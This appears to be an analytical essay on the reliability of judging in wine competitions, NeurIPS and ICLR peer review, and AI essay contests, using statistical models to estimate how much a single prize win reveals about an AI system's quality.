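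The scores are also less exact than they look. Many competitions follow the rules of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV), which award bronze at 80 points, silver at 85 and gold at 90. In a sample of 8,400 scores given under these rules, Bodington and a co-author found spikes just below the thresholds. A plausible explanation is that some judges decide a wine doesn't deserve gold, then give it the highest silver score as a consolation. If so, an average gives the same weight to the step from 89 to 90, which is a decision about a medal, as to the step from 86 to 87, which may mean almost nothing.

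### Are judges better at rejecting than at ranking?

Competitions are an unusually hard place to use wine expertise, so judges' inconsistency there doesn't necessarily mean that the expertise is mostly an illusion. Dan Berger, a wine columnist and judge, recalls in *Rating Wine* (Berger, 2026) that a competition in 2006 asked him to evaluate 90 syrahs and then 90 petite sirahs in six hours, or two minutes per wine without breaks. He says the results were "anything but precise". Hodgson thinks that some tasters have exceptional abilities when they sit alone, but he told the NZ Herald that judging 100 wines at a sitting is "beyond human ability".

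Ratings from wine publications seem to agree more closely than results from the competitions Hodgson studied. *An Analysis of Wine Critic Consensus* compares ratings of 853 wines from Washington and California and finds moderately high correlations between most pairs of prominent US publications. Agreement was unrelated to whether the publications tasted blind, so seeing the labels doesn't seem to explain it. These correlations don't show how well a critic agrees with himself, though, which can only be measured by having him rate the same wine more than once.

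Judges may also be better at spotting bad wines than at choosing between good ones. Hodgson found that the State Fair judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. This could be partly because "No award" can cover everything from a slightly dull wine to an undrinkable one, so two quite different low opinions may count as a match.

Better evidence comes from the Judgment of Paris, a 1976 tasting at which a Californian white, Chateau Montelena, beat its French rivals. *Wine Stars & Bars* (Bodington, 2025) reanalyses the nine official judges' scores for the ten white wines using a Plackett–Luce model. The model gives each wine *i* a value *v*ᵢ, the probability that a judge will like it best. The probability of a complete ranking is the first wine's share of all the values, multiplied by the second wine's share of the values that remain, and so on down the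 ranking. Bodington looks for the values that make the judges' actual rankings most likely.

The winner changes. A French wine, Meursault Charmes, gets 0.27 and Chateau Montelena gets 0.24. In this model, the probability that a judge prefers wine *i* to wine *j* is

*v*ᵢ/(*v*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ).

A judge would therefore prefer the Meursault to the Montelena only about 53 per cent of the time. The Meursault would beat the ninth-place wine, which has a value of 0.03, about 90 per cent of the time. The last-place wine had a total score of 42, while the next lowest had 88. The panel could tell weak wines from strong ones, but the data can't show which of the top two was better, even though the tasting is famous for that result. The judges reportedly discussed the wines while scoring them, so even their agreement about the weak ones may be partly due to those discussions.

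Bodington proposes a "vinegar axiom" that even unskilled judges can identify a very flawed wine and will agree with skilled judges about it. This seems right, but it covers only the easy cases. The important question for a competition is how large a flaw must be before judges reliably notice it.

The noise floor is the smallest difference in score between two entries that can be told apart from chance variation in judging. *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois, 2025) estimated it for 464 dry wines at the 2022 Citadelles du Vin, a French competition with juries of five. It averaged about 2 points out of 100 and ranged from about 1.4 to 2.7 depending on the jury. Two wines with average scores of 89 and 90 would therefore be on opposite sides of the OIV's gold threshold, even though the difference is too small to be good evidence that one is better. The estimates come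 from a lenient test that makes no correction for comparing many pairs of wines, and a stricter test would give larger noise floors.

The raw scores had a long tail at the bottom. The worst white wine was nearly 16 points below the median, while the best was less than 7 above it, so the clearest differences were between poor wines and everything else. The tail disappeared when De Nicolò and Dubois adjusted for differences between judges and between juries, so harsh juries may have created some of it.

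If panels can screen out weak entries but struggle to rank strong ones, a common medal may be more trustworthy than a rare one, though less informative. Two of the largest international competitions, the Decanter World Wine Awards and the International Wine & Spirit Competition, give medals to more than 80 per cent of entries. A medal there mostly shows that a wine was not among the worst fifth, which panels can probably judge. To award first place, they have to rank the strongest wines against each other, which is the comparison they find hardest.

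The International Wine Challenge in London separates the two tasks. Its co-chairman, Charles Metcalfe, described the procedure in a comment on *Are wine competitions reliable?* (Goode, 2009), a blog post about Hodgson's findings. Judges spend five days sorting wines into those that deserve a medal, a commendation or nothing, then four days tasting the possible medallists again. This is a sensible use of limited attention. Goode, one of the Challenge's panel chairs, had some confidence that Hodgson's findings wouldn't apply to it. Another reader suggested the right test, which was to enter the same wine two or three times, but neither Goode nor Metcalfe offered any results from one.

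### Can a test pick out good judges?

Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, blamed poor results on judges' lack of training in sensory perception. If she is right, competitions could improve by testing judges and accepting only those who pass. Hodgson and Cao designed such a test in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2014). Judges pass by giving similar awards to identical wines, and Hodgson and Cao varied how similar the awards had to be.

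They also calculated how likely a judge was to pass by luck, which matters a great deal when the test is short. Suppose a judge tastes three identical glasses and gives each one no award, bronze, silver or gold at random, with equal probability. There are 4³ = 64 possible results. A strict test that requires the same award for all three glasses would accept 4 of them, or about 6 per cent. A test that also accepts any mixture of two neighbouring awards, such as silver and gold, would accept 22, or about 34 per cent. Requiring the judge to pass the strict test again on a second set of three glasses would reduce the chance of passing by luck to about 0.4 per cent, but it would also fail more good judges who happened to make one mistake.

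When Hodgson and Cao applied their test to the results of a major competition, few judges passed. Many of those who failed had vast professional experience in the wine industry, so a long career is poor evidence that someone is a consistent judge. Hodgson and Cao concluded that experts may be unable to give consistent evaluations at wine competitions. Another possible explanation is that people in the wine industry get a lot of practice but little feedback on their consistency. A winemaker or merchant can taste for thirty years without finding out that they gave the same wine two different scores.

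### From wine to essays

Some of the inconsistency in wine judging has physical causes. Alcohol and tannin dull the palate, a sweet wine changes the taste of the dry one after it, and wine changes as it warms up. None of this affects someone reading an essay. An essay judge can also take notes, wait a day before deciding, and reread the two finalists side by side.

Essays also have faults that a judge can point to. If one philosopher notices that an essay's third premise contradicts its first, the other judges can check the two sentences. A wine judge who finds a wine "hollow" can only ask colleagues to taste it again. Discussion should therefore correct more mistakes in an essay contest than in a wine contest, at least mistakes of logic or fact. It will help less when judges disagree about whether a thesis is interesting.

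But several of the problems in wine judging don't depend on tasting. An essay's score is still only one of several scores the same judge might have given. Standards can drift over a long batch of entries, and a judge who knows the score needed for a prize can decide whether an entry deserves one and then pick a score to match. Bodington points out that *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes similar variation among doctors making diagnoses, experts matching fingerprints and judges sentencing criminals. These people work mostly with images and documents, so it would be surprising if essay readers didn't vary too.

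The difference between screening and ranking probably applies to essays too. A panel of philosophers should have little trouble rejecting an essay that misunderstands its own topic, but choosing the best of ten competent essays is much harder. If many entrants use the same few AI models, and those models reliably produce fluent, well-organised prose, their entries could be closer in quality than human submissions usually are. The judges' repeated scores would then match less well, even if the judges were just as careful.

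Essay contests also have no easy way to measure how noisy their judges are. An organiser could send a judge the same essay again after six months, but the judge might remember both the essay and the score. Rewording the essay would make it harder to recognise, but the judge would then be scoring a different text. A more practical method is to give the same entries to two separate panels and compare their choices, although this mixes each judge's own noise with real differences in taste.

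## Would a second panel choose the same winners? The evidence from peer review

Prize organizers rarely send every entry to two separate panels, because it doubles the work. But one large scientific conference has twice had two panels review the same sample of its submissions.

Peer review, in which researchers judge each other's work before publication, is also the closest match to judging AI-written essays. Reviewers are experts who read long texts, look for flaws in the argument and decide how original and important it is. In machine learning, where the top conferences matter as much as journals, the process also resembles a contest. Authors submit thousands of papers for a limited number of places, and a few of the accepted papers get special recognition. But most machine learning papers contain experiments or proofs, which give reviewers more to check than a philosophy essay does, so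 if anything they should find it easier to agree.

### The NeurIPS experiments

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as chairs of the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. Each committee had at least three reviewers and an area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviews and recommends a decision. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9 per cent.

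By 2021 the conference was receiving more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers suspected that its decisions had become more random. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers. They recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each paper and split them at random between two copies of it. The reviewers didn't know that a second copy existed. This time the committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23.0 per cent.

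A disagreement rate of 23 per cent may sound tolerable. However, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The counts from 2021 show that these are the same fact:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

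The committees disagreed about 107 + 96 = 203 of the 882 papers, or 23.0 per cent. But they made only 206 + 195 = 401 acceptances between them, so 50.6 per cent of the acceptances (203/401) were of papers that the other committee rejected. The first figure looks better because it includes 580 papers that neither committee accepted, many of which were presumably easy to turn down. In general, if each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers and the two disagree about a share *d*, switching committees would change *d*/(2*a*) of the accepted list.

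The 580 also include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. Leaving these out raises the disagreement rate to 26.6 per cent and doesn't affect the other figure. In 2014 the committees agreed on accepting 22 papers and split on 43, so 43 of their 87 combined acceptances, or 49 per cent, would have changed. That experiment was small, and Cortes and Lawrence think the share of accepted papers that would be accepted again in a rerun could be anywhere from about 38 to 64 per cent.

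The committees still did much better than chance. If the 2021 committees had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have agreed on about 46 acceptances instead of 99 and disagreed on 35.1 per cent of all papers. Their actual disagreement rate was about a third lower.

Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions. In 48 per cent of responses, the area chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45 per cent they stood by their own decision, and in only 7 per cent they thought the other committee was right. Some cases were more worrying, because one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

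If borderline cases count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls to 16 per cent. That is a fair defence of the reviewers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use an acceptance as evidence, because a paper that got in when one committee was slightly more generous still got in partly by luck.

The experiment may have slightly exaggerated the noise, because some authors put more effort into replying to the committee that had given them better scores. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to that committee. But only two of those papers were accepted, so these cases can explain very few of the 203 splits.

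### Why stricter selection is more arbitrary

NeurIPS honours a small number of accepted papers with an oral presentation or a "spotlight", while the rest appear only as posters. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for these honours and the other chose 25, with three papers in common. Random choices would have had about 0.8 in common on average, so the committees agreed only a little more than they would have by chance.

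The committees were no more likely to accept each other's spotlights than each other's posters. They rejected 26 of the 48 spotlights (54 per cent) and 51 per cent of the posters. They accepted all six of the papers that the other had chosen for oral presentations, but only as posters. Area chairs and conference organisers choose spotlights and oral presentations partly for their interest to a broad audience, which may be more subjective than quality.

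Beygelzimer and colleagues used the area chairs' notes on borderline decisions to estimate what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more generous:

| What the conference accepts | Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only orals and spotlights | 3.1% | 89% | 8% |
| Actual list without borderline posters | 16.0% | 63% | 25% |
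| Actual list | 22.7% | 51% | 35% |
| Actual list plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 43% | 35% |

Chance alone would produce part of this pattern. Two committees that each picked 3 per cent of papers at random would disagree on 97 per cent of their choices, while two that picked 34 per cent would disagree on 66 per cent. The last column adjusts for this, and the strict committees still do worse. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore expect that making the conference much more selective would make it more arbitrary, though they doubt that making it less selective would help much.

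A simple model explains why. Suppose the two committees' average scores follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.59, as the final scores in 2021 did. If each committee accepts 22.7 per cent of papers, the second will accept about 51 per cent of the first one's choices, which is close to what happened. If each accepts 3.1 per cent, the second will accept only about 26 per cent of the first one's choices. The higher the bar, the more a paper needs luck as well as quality to clear it, and that luck doesn't carry over to the second committee. The real committees agreed on even fewer orals and spotlights than the model predicts, 3 instead of about 7.

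A contest with one winner is more selective than any of these cases. If 200 people enter, the panel picks the top 0.5 per cent. A second panel of equally good judges would probably choose a different winner, unless one entry was far better than the rest or many judges read every entry. Cortes and Lawrence found in simulations that adding reviewers makes decisions more consistent, although each extra reviewer helps less than the one before. The AI Philosophy Competition has at least twelve judges, which will reduce the noise a lot if they all read the leading essays, but much less if only two or three read each essay.

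### How much of a score is opinion?

Cortes and Lawrence also examined about 6,000 individual scores from 2014. They split the score that reviewer *j* gave to paper *i* into three parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ.

Here *f*ᵢ is the part of the paper's score that all reviewers share, *b*ⱼ is the reviewer's overall generosity or harshness, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. About half of the variation left after correcting for harsh and generous reviewers came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

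The individual part may account for more than half of the variation in a reviewer's corrected scores. Averaging three reviewers' scores should cut the variance of that part to a third, so the correlation between two committees' averages should be about 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence call this consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's prediction for two single reviewers. One possible explanation for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, which would make their opinions look more widely shared than they were. A correlation of 0.55 between committees would imply that only about 29 per cent of the variation in one reviewer's corrected scores is shared with reviewers on another committee.

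Other fields have found similar results. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of journal reviewers. It found a mean intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability, of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The NeurIPS committees' 35 per cent improvement on chance is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.35, roughly twice that of individual journal reviewers. This is unsurprising, because each committee combined several opinions.

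Grant reviewers can agree even less. Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found essentially no agreement about their quality. However, all 25 projects had eventually won funding, so the reviewers had to distinguish between strong proposals, a task at which the wine judges and the committees choosing spotlights also failed.

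Some disagreement is probably unavoidable, even among people who know the work as well as anyone could. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that when co-authors ranked papers they had written together, they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

Getting rid of disagreement wouldn't necessarily make the decisions better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They add that if a committee makes mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that the same kind of paper doesn't lose every time.

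### Committees are better at catching weak papers

After the 2014 experiment, the computer scientist Eric Price suggested in *The NIPS Experiment* that, as a rule of thumb, half of the submissions are poor and reliably rejected, and a coin flip decides the rest. Committees would then disagree about 25 per cent of papers and half of the accepted list would change, which is almost exactly what happened. But Price found that the opposite model also fits, with 7 per cent of papers certain to get in and the other 93 per cent facing a lottery. The number of disagreements alone doesn't show whether committees are good at finding weak papers or excellent ones.

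Cortes and Lawrence's citation data favour the first possibility. Seven years after the conference, they counted each paper's citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.05. Reviewers' scores were therefore almost no help in predicting which accepted papers would become influential. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere or online. Among these, the correlation was 0.22, so papers with very low scores tended to have less influence later.

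Part of this contrast is a statistical effect. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and this narrow range lowers the correlation, as it may have done for the wine judges. If scores had the same relationship with citations across all submissions, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The actual 0.05 is about two standard errors lower, which suggests, but does not firmly establish, that the relationship is weaker among accepted papers. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but reviewers clearly missed some important work, because the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

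Journal editors also seem to screen out a lot of weak AI-written work. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* after the release of ChatGPT. Editors rejected without review 69.6 per cent of submissions with heavily AI-written abstracts, compared with 43.7 per cent of those with little or no AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors mostly judged quality and probably did not recognise the AI writing. The difference became statistically insignificant in comparisons of papers by the same author, so the editors may have been detecting weaker authors more than any harm AI did to a given paper.

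Reviewers can also reject good work. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an older experiment in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the journals that had already accepted them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. The journals rejected eight of the nine papers that went through review again, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". A journal that rejects 80 per cent of submissions would reject about seven of nine papers picked at random. The result therefore suggests that the previously accepted papers did little or no better than random submissions would have, although nine is a very small sample.

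### Conferences since 2021

The two NeurIPS experiments are still the only direct measurements of how much a new committee would change a conference's decisions, according to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026). Huang uses public scores to estimate the disagreement rate at the ICLR conference and gets 20 to 25 per cent for 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. These estimates are probably somewhat too low. On the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the same method gave 21.9 per cent with four reviewers per paper, while the real rate, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6 per cent.

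Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, reach a gloomier conclusion from the scores reviewers give before discussion. In their simulations, new reviewers would accept 56 per cent of the papers originally accepted at ICLR 2023, but only 47 per cent at ICLR 2027, compared with 32 per cent if papers were picked at random. The chance of rejecting a paper that belongs in the top tenth rose from about one in eight to one in four.

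Careless reviewing doesn't seem to be the cause. From 2023 to 2025, disagreement between reviewers of the same paper fell slightly, but the papers became harder to tell apart. The estimated variance between papers fell by a third, and by 2025 six in ten scores were one of the two ratings just above and below the acceptance threshold. In 2027 the number of papers more than doubled, and the conference used a scale with only four levels and about three reviews per paper. In the simulation, 21 per cent of papers tied at the cutoff score. An essay contest with a coarse scale could have the same problem.

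Discussion can apparently bring the judges on one panel much closer to each other without bringing them closer to what another panel thinks. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers talked. But in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. If a prize jury is unanimous after meeting, the scores the judges wrote down beforehand are better evidence of how clear the decision was than the unanimous vote.

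### Reviews written with AI

Many reviewers now use AI to write their reviews, which could shift scores in ways that a second human panel wouldn't reproduce. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 15.8 per cent of reviews at ICLR 2024 had AI assistance. These reviews gave scores only 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale than human reviews of the same papers, but borderline papers with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one.

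Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared about 9,000 AI-written and 9,000 human reviews from ICLR 2026. Scores averaged 4.43 in the AI-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The AI-written reviews commented on reproducibility more than twice as often and focused less on clarity. The two sets covered different papers, so differences between the papers could explain some of the gap in scores. At *Organization Science*, Gartenberg and colleagues found that AI-written reviews focused more on theory and less on data but had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a paper.

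The best-designed study found no effect on scores from letting reviewers use AI. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran a randomised trial at ICML 2026, another major machine learning conference. Some papers went only to reviewers barred from using AI, while others could go to reviewers allowed to use it for limited tasks, such as understanding a paper or polishing their own text. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, and the acceptance rates were 27.0 and 26.5 per cent.

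This doesn't rule out the effect that Russo Latona and colleagues found. Many reviewers broke the rules. For papers moved to the strict policy, a detector classified only 59 per cent of reviews as human-written, compared with 37 per cent under the permissive one. If an AI-written review adds 0.14 points, a difference of 22 percentage points in AI use would change the average by about 0.03 points, which is within the trial's margin of error. The trial does show that allowing limited AI help made little difference in practice.

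Letting AI do the whole review is a much bigger change. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers of ICLR 2026 papers. The humans' scores averaged 4.3, while the models' averages ranged from 6.8 to 7.9. An organiser could correct for uniformly higher scores by ranking the entries, but the models' rankings have limits too. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones but did not reproduce the human distinction between papers chosen for oral presentations and those chosen for ordinary posters. The NeurIPS committees barely agreed on that distinction, so the failure may not be due entirely to the models.

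*APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI models disagreed with each other less often than the human committees at NeurIPS had. But models with similar training may share preferences, and a shared preference for AI-written work would matter a great deal when measuring AI ability. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than matched human-written ones. For the 15 pairs with the largest gaps, people who didn't know who had written the papers chose the human-written one in 57 per cent of their judgments and the AI-written one in 33 per cent. With only 30 judgments, this is weak evidence that the human-written papers were better, but it doesn't support the AI reviewers' preference.

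If judges in the AI Philosophy Competition relied on chatbots to assess the essays, this kind of favouritism might partly cancel out, because every entry is supposed to be mostly AI-generated. It would remain in a contest that compared AI essays with human ones, where two panels using the same chatbot could both wrongly conclude that the AI had won.

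## How much can one win show when judging is noisy?

A prize awarded by noisy judges is evidence that an entry is good, because good entries win more often than bad ones. But it is usually weaker evidence than it seems, and a simple model shows by how much.

### Quality plus noise

Suppose that judge *j*'s score for essay *i* is the essay's quality plus random noise:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

The reliability of a single judge, *r*, is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the scores. If *k* judges score every essay independently, averaging their scores divides the variance of the noise by *k* and leaves the variance of quality alone. On a scale where one judge's scores have a variance of 1, quality has variance *r* and noise has variance 1 − *r*, so the reliability of the panel is

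*R* = *r*/(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. The model assumes that the organisers have corrected for harsh and generous judges, and it leaves out biases that judges share, such as a tendency to favour persuasive writing.

Suppose three judges each read all 100 essays in a contest. The essays' quality has a standard deviation of 6 points out of 100, and each judge has a reliability of 0.34, the average for journal reviewers. Each judge's noise then has a standard deviation of about 8.4 points, and the panel's reliability is 1.02/1.68, or about 0.61.

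If two essays are equally good, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of *σ*√(2/*k*), where *σ* is the noise of one judge and *k* is the number of judges. The difference will stay within 1.96 times that figure, the noise floor, 95 per cent of the time. With three judges and a *σ* of 8.4, the noise floor is 1.96 × 8.4 × √(2/3), or about 13 points.

The gap between first and second place will usually be much smaller, averaging about 2.8 points in a field of 100. When the gap is that size, the winner is really the better of the two essays only about 62 per cent of the time.

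### How good is the winning entry?

The best of 100 essays should be well above average. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the average value of the largest of *n* draws from a normal distribution. That average is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. For other sizes, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, which is about 3.24 for 1,000 draws.

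The essay with the highest score is usually not as good as its score suggests, because some of that score is luck. Its score is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean score, but scores correlate with quality at √*R*, so its quality is on average only √*R* × 2.51 standard deviations above the mean quality.

| Judges reading every essay | Panel reliability | Noise floor, in points | Winner's average quality, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that the best essay wins |
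|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 23 | 1.46 | about 15% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 13 | 1.95 | about 29% |
| 12 | 0.86 | 7 | 2.33 | about 55% |
| Perfect judging | 1 | 0 | 2.51 | 100% |

With three judges, the winner scores about 19 points above the mean, but a second panel would on average put it only about 12 points above. The winner is probably not the best essay, but it is still very good, since an essay 1.95 standard deviations above the mean beats about 97 per cent of the field.

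The essay *why the tails come apart* explains why this happens whenever two things are imperfectly correlated. Very few entries are at the extreme top in quality, and there is no reason to expect them to be especially lucky too. Many more are slightly less good, and one of those is likely to be lucky enough to score higher than the best. A reader ran simulations and found that the same item came top on two measures more than half the time only if their correlation was above roughly 0.95, although smaller groups needed less. In this example, a correlation of 0.95 between scores and quality would take about 18 judges.

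The normal distribution matters because it makes the best essay only a little better than the next few. An essay 4 standard deviations above the mean, which would be very rare among 100 entries, would win about 79 per cent of the time with three judges. So a contest can fairly reliably find an essay that good if one is entered.

### What a win says about the system

Someone measuring an AI system wants to know whether its essays are generally better than the field's, but a win is a result for only one essay. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a claim. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the result if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

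Suppose an AI system submits one of the 100 essays. On average, its essays are either as good as everyone else's or better by one standard deviation, which is 6 points, and in both cases their quality varies as much as the field's. If the system is only as good as the field, it wins 1 per cent of the time, and if it is better, it wins about 5.5 per cent of the time with three judges. The likelihood ratio for a win is therefore about 5.5. After a win, someone who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the system was better should raise that to about 58 per cent.

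A single win is meaningful evidence, but far from proof. Perfect judging would only raise the ratio from about 3.8 with one judge to 8.2, because even a perfect panel would have seen just one essay, and an ordinary system sometimes produces an excellent one.

A loss is even weaker evidence about a system's quality than a win. The better system loses about 94.5 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 99 per cent, so the likelihood ratio for a loss is about 0.95. Even a system whose essays were better by two standard deviations would win only about 19 per cent of the time. If the organisers publish only the winner's name, the other 99 entrants learn almost nothing about their systems.

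### Many entries and missing losses

A win is weaker evidence when the system submitted several entries. Suppose 40 of the 100 essays come from the same system. If it is no better than the field, it still wins 40 per cent of the time. If it is better by one standard deviation, it wins about 83 per cent of the time, and the likelihood ratio for a win falls from 5.5 to 2.1. A loss becomes more informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.28, so failing to win with 40 entries is stronger evidence against the system than winning is in its favour.

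A system can even win most of the time by entering a lot of mediocre work. If 90 AI essays compete against 10 human ones, and the AI essays are worse by half a standard deviation on average, an AI essay will still win about 78 per cent of the time. If the AI essays were equally good, one would win 90 per cent of the time. An AI win is therefore only very slight evidence that the AI essays are as good as the human ones, rather than worse.

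Variability has a similar effect. *Asymptotic Probabilities of Attaining the Maximum in Heterogeneous Gaussian Samples* (Zhang, Miao and Mao, 2026) studies which of two groups contains the largest value when the groups differ in size and spread. For example, if 50 human and 50 AI essays are equally good on average, but the quality of the AI essays varies 1.5 times as much, an AI essay will win about 83 per cent of the time with three judges.

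The same problem arises when a system enters many contests and people hear only about the wins. Suppose it submits one essay to each of 20 contests like the one above. An ordinary system will win at least one about 18 per cent of the time, and the better system about 68 per cent, so news of a win has a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. With 100 contests, the ordinary system will win at least one 63 per cent of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.6.

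Knowing about the losses can reverse the conclusion. If the system won exactly 1 of the 100 contests, the odds are about 19 to 1 against its being better, because the better system would win five or six on average. Someone who hears only "our model won a prize" can't tell whether it won once in 100 attempts or on its first attempt.

Publishing every entry's score solves much of the problem. With three judges, a score at the field's average has a likelihood ratio of about 0.74, so even an unremarkable result is some evidence. More importantly, the evidence accumulates across entries. If 20 essays from the system, each judged by a different panel, averaged 6 points above the field, the likelihood ratio would be over 400, even if none won. However, a bias shared by the judges in favour of the system's style would produce the same pattern.

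### How much do judges of stories and arguments agree?

The example borrowed its reliability from journal reviewers. For other tasks, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, compiled published measurements of how closely people agree. Some of them are close to what prize judges do:

| What people judged | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 48 stories, on pass-or-fail tests of craft | Experts | 0.27 for exposition and coherence, about 0.4 for originality, 0.66 for theme |
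| Which of two prose excerpts was better | Readers with graduate training in writing | 0.41 to 0.67 |
| The same choice | Lay readers | 0.08 to 0.26 |
| Screenplays | Readers for the Black List, a script evaluation service | 0.29 to 0.37 |
| Quality of arguments | Seven raters | 0.22 at most |
| Quality of arguments in public comments | Raters of 84 comments | 0.14 to 0.20 |

The studies use kappa and similar measures, which aren't strictly interchangeable. For a single judge, 0.34 looks reasonable for fiction and somewhat generous for arguments. If a single judge of arguments has a reliability of 0.2, a panel of three has about 0.43, and reaching the 0.61 in the example would take about six judges. Philosophers judging philosophy essays may do better than these raters, but that would have to be measured.

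An agreement figure can be high because it combines many judges. Spangher and colleagues also list a study in which ten poets rated the creativity of 205 poems with an agreement of 0.83. That figure is for the average of all ten poets' ratings. Working backwards with the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.33 for a single poet, almost the same as for a journal reviewer.

Training seems to help, since the trained readers agreed much more than the lay readers when choosing between excerpts. The trained readers may have agreed more because they notice more, or because they learned the same preferences on similar courses.

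*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that low agreement between individuals matters less than one would expect from these numbers. Three students gave yes-or-no verdicts on the coherence, realism and plot completion of 50 AI-written stories. Agreement between pairs of students was low, with an average kappa of about 0.22. Yet each student matched the majority verdict 75 to 87 per cent of the time, which Tan and colleagues take as evidence of "a coherent aggregated signal".

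But each student's own vote counted towards the majority. If three people voted by flipping fair coins, each would match the majority 75 per cent of the time, because a person is outvoted only when the other two both vote the other way. Two of the three students did no better than that. The average match of 79 per cent implies that the students were unanimous on about 37 per cent of verdicts, compared with 25 per cent for coin flips.

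The majority vote contains some signal. If we treat the kappa of 0.22 as the reliability of one student, the formula gives about 0.46 for all three together. That roughly doubles the reliability, but more than half of the variation is still noise. The result supports using several judges, but not treating their majority as the right answer or any one of them as about 80 per cent accurate.

The same flaw makes the AI judge in that study look worse than it was. The AI matched the students' majority 83 per cent of the time, but it had no vote in that majority, so random guessing would have matched only 50 per cent of the time. Comparing its figure directly with the students' figures is unfair to the AI, because the students' own votes counted towards the majority.

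### Is disagreement error or taste?

So far, the model treats everything that judges don't share as noise. Many researchers object to this. Some, including Barbara Plank, who works on language technology, argue that disagreement between people who label text is often information about how they differ.

The model can include taste by splitting the noise in two:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ + *t*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here *t*ᵢⱼ is judge *j*'s lasting personal reaction to entry *i*, and *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever would change if the same judge scored it again. The wine judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.5 with their own repeat scores and 0.34 with other judges' scores, so about 34 per cent of the variation in a judge's scores is shared with other judges, 16 per cent is lasting personal taste and 50 per cent changes each time. Taste may account for more of the disagreement between essay judges, who can reread before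 they decide.

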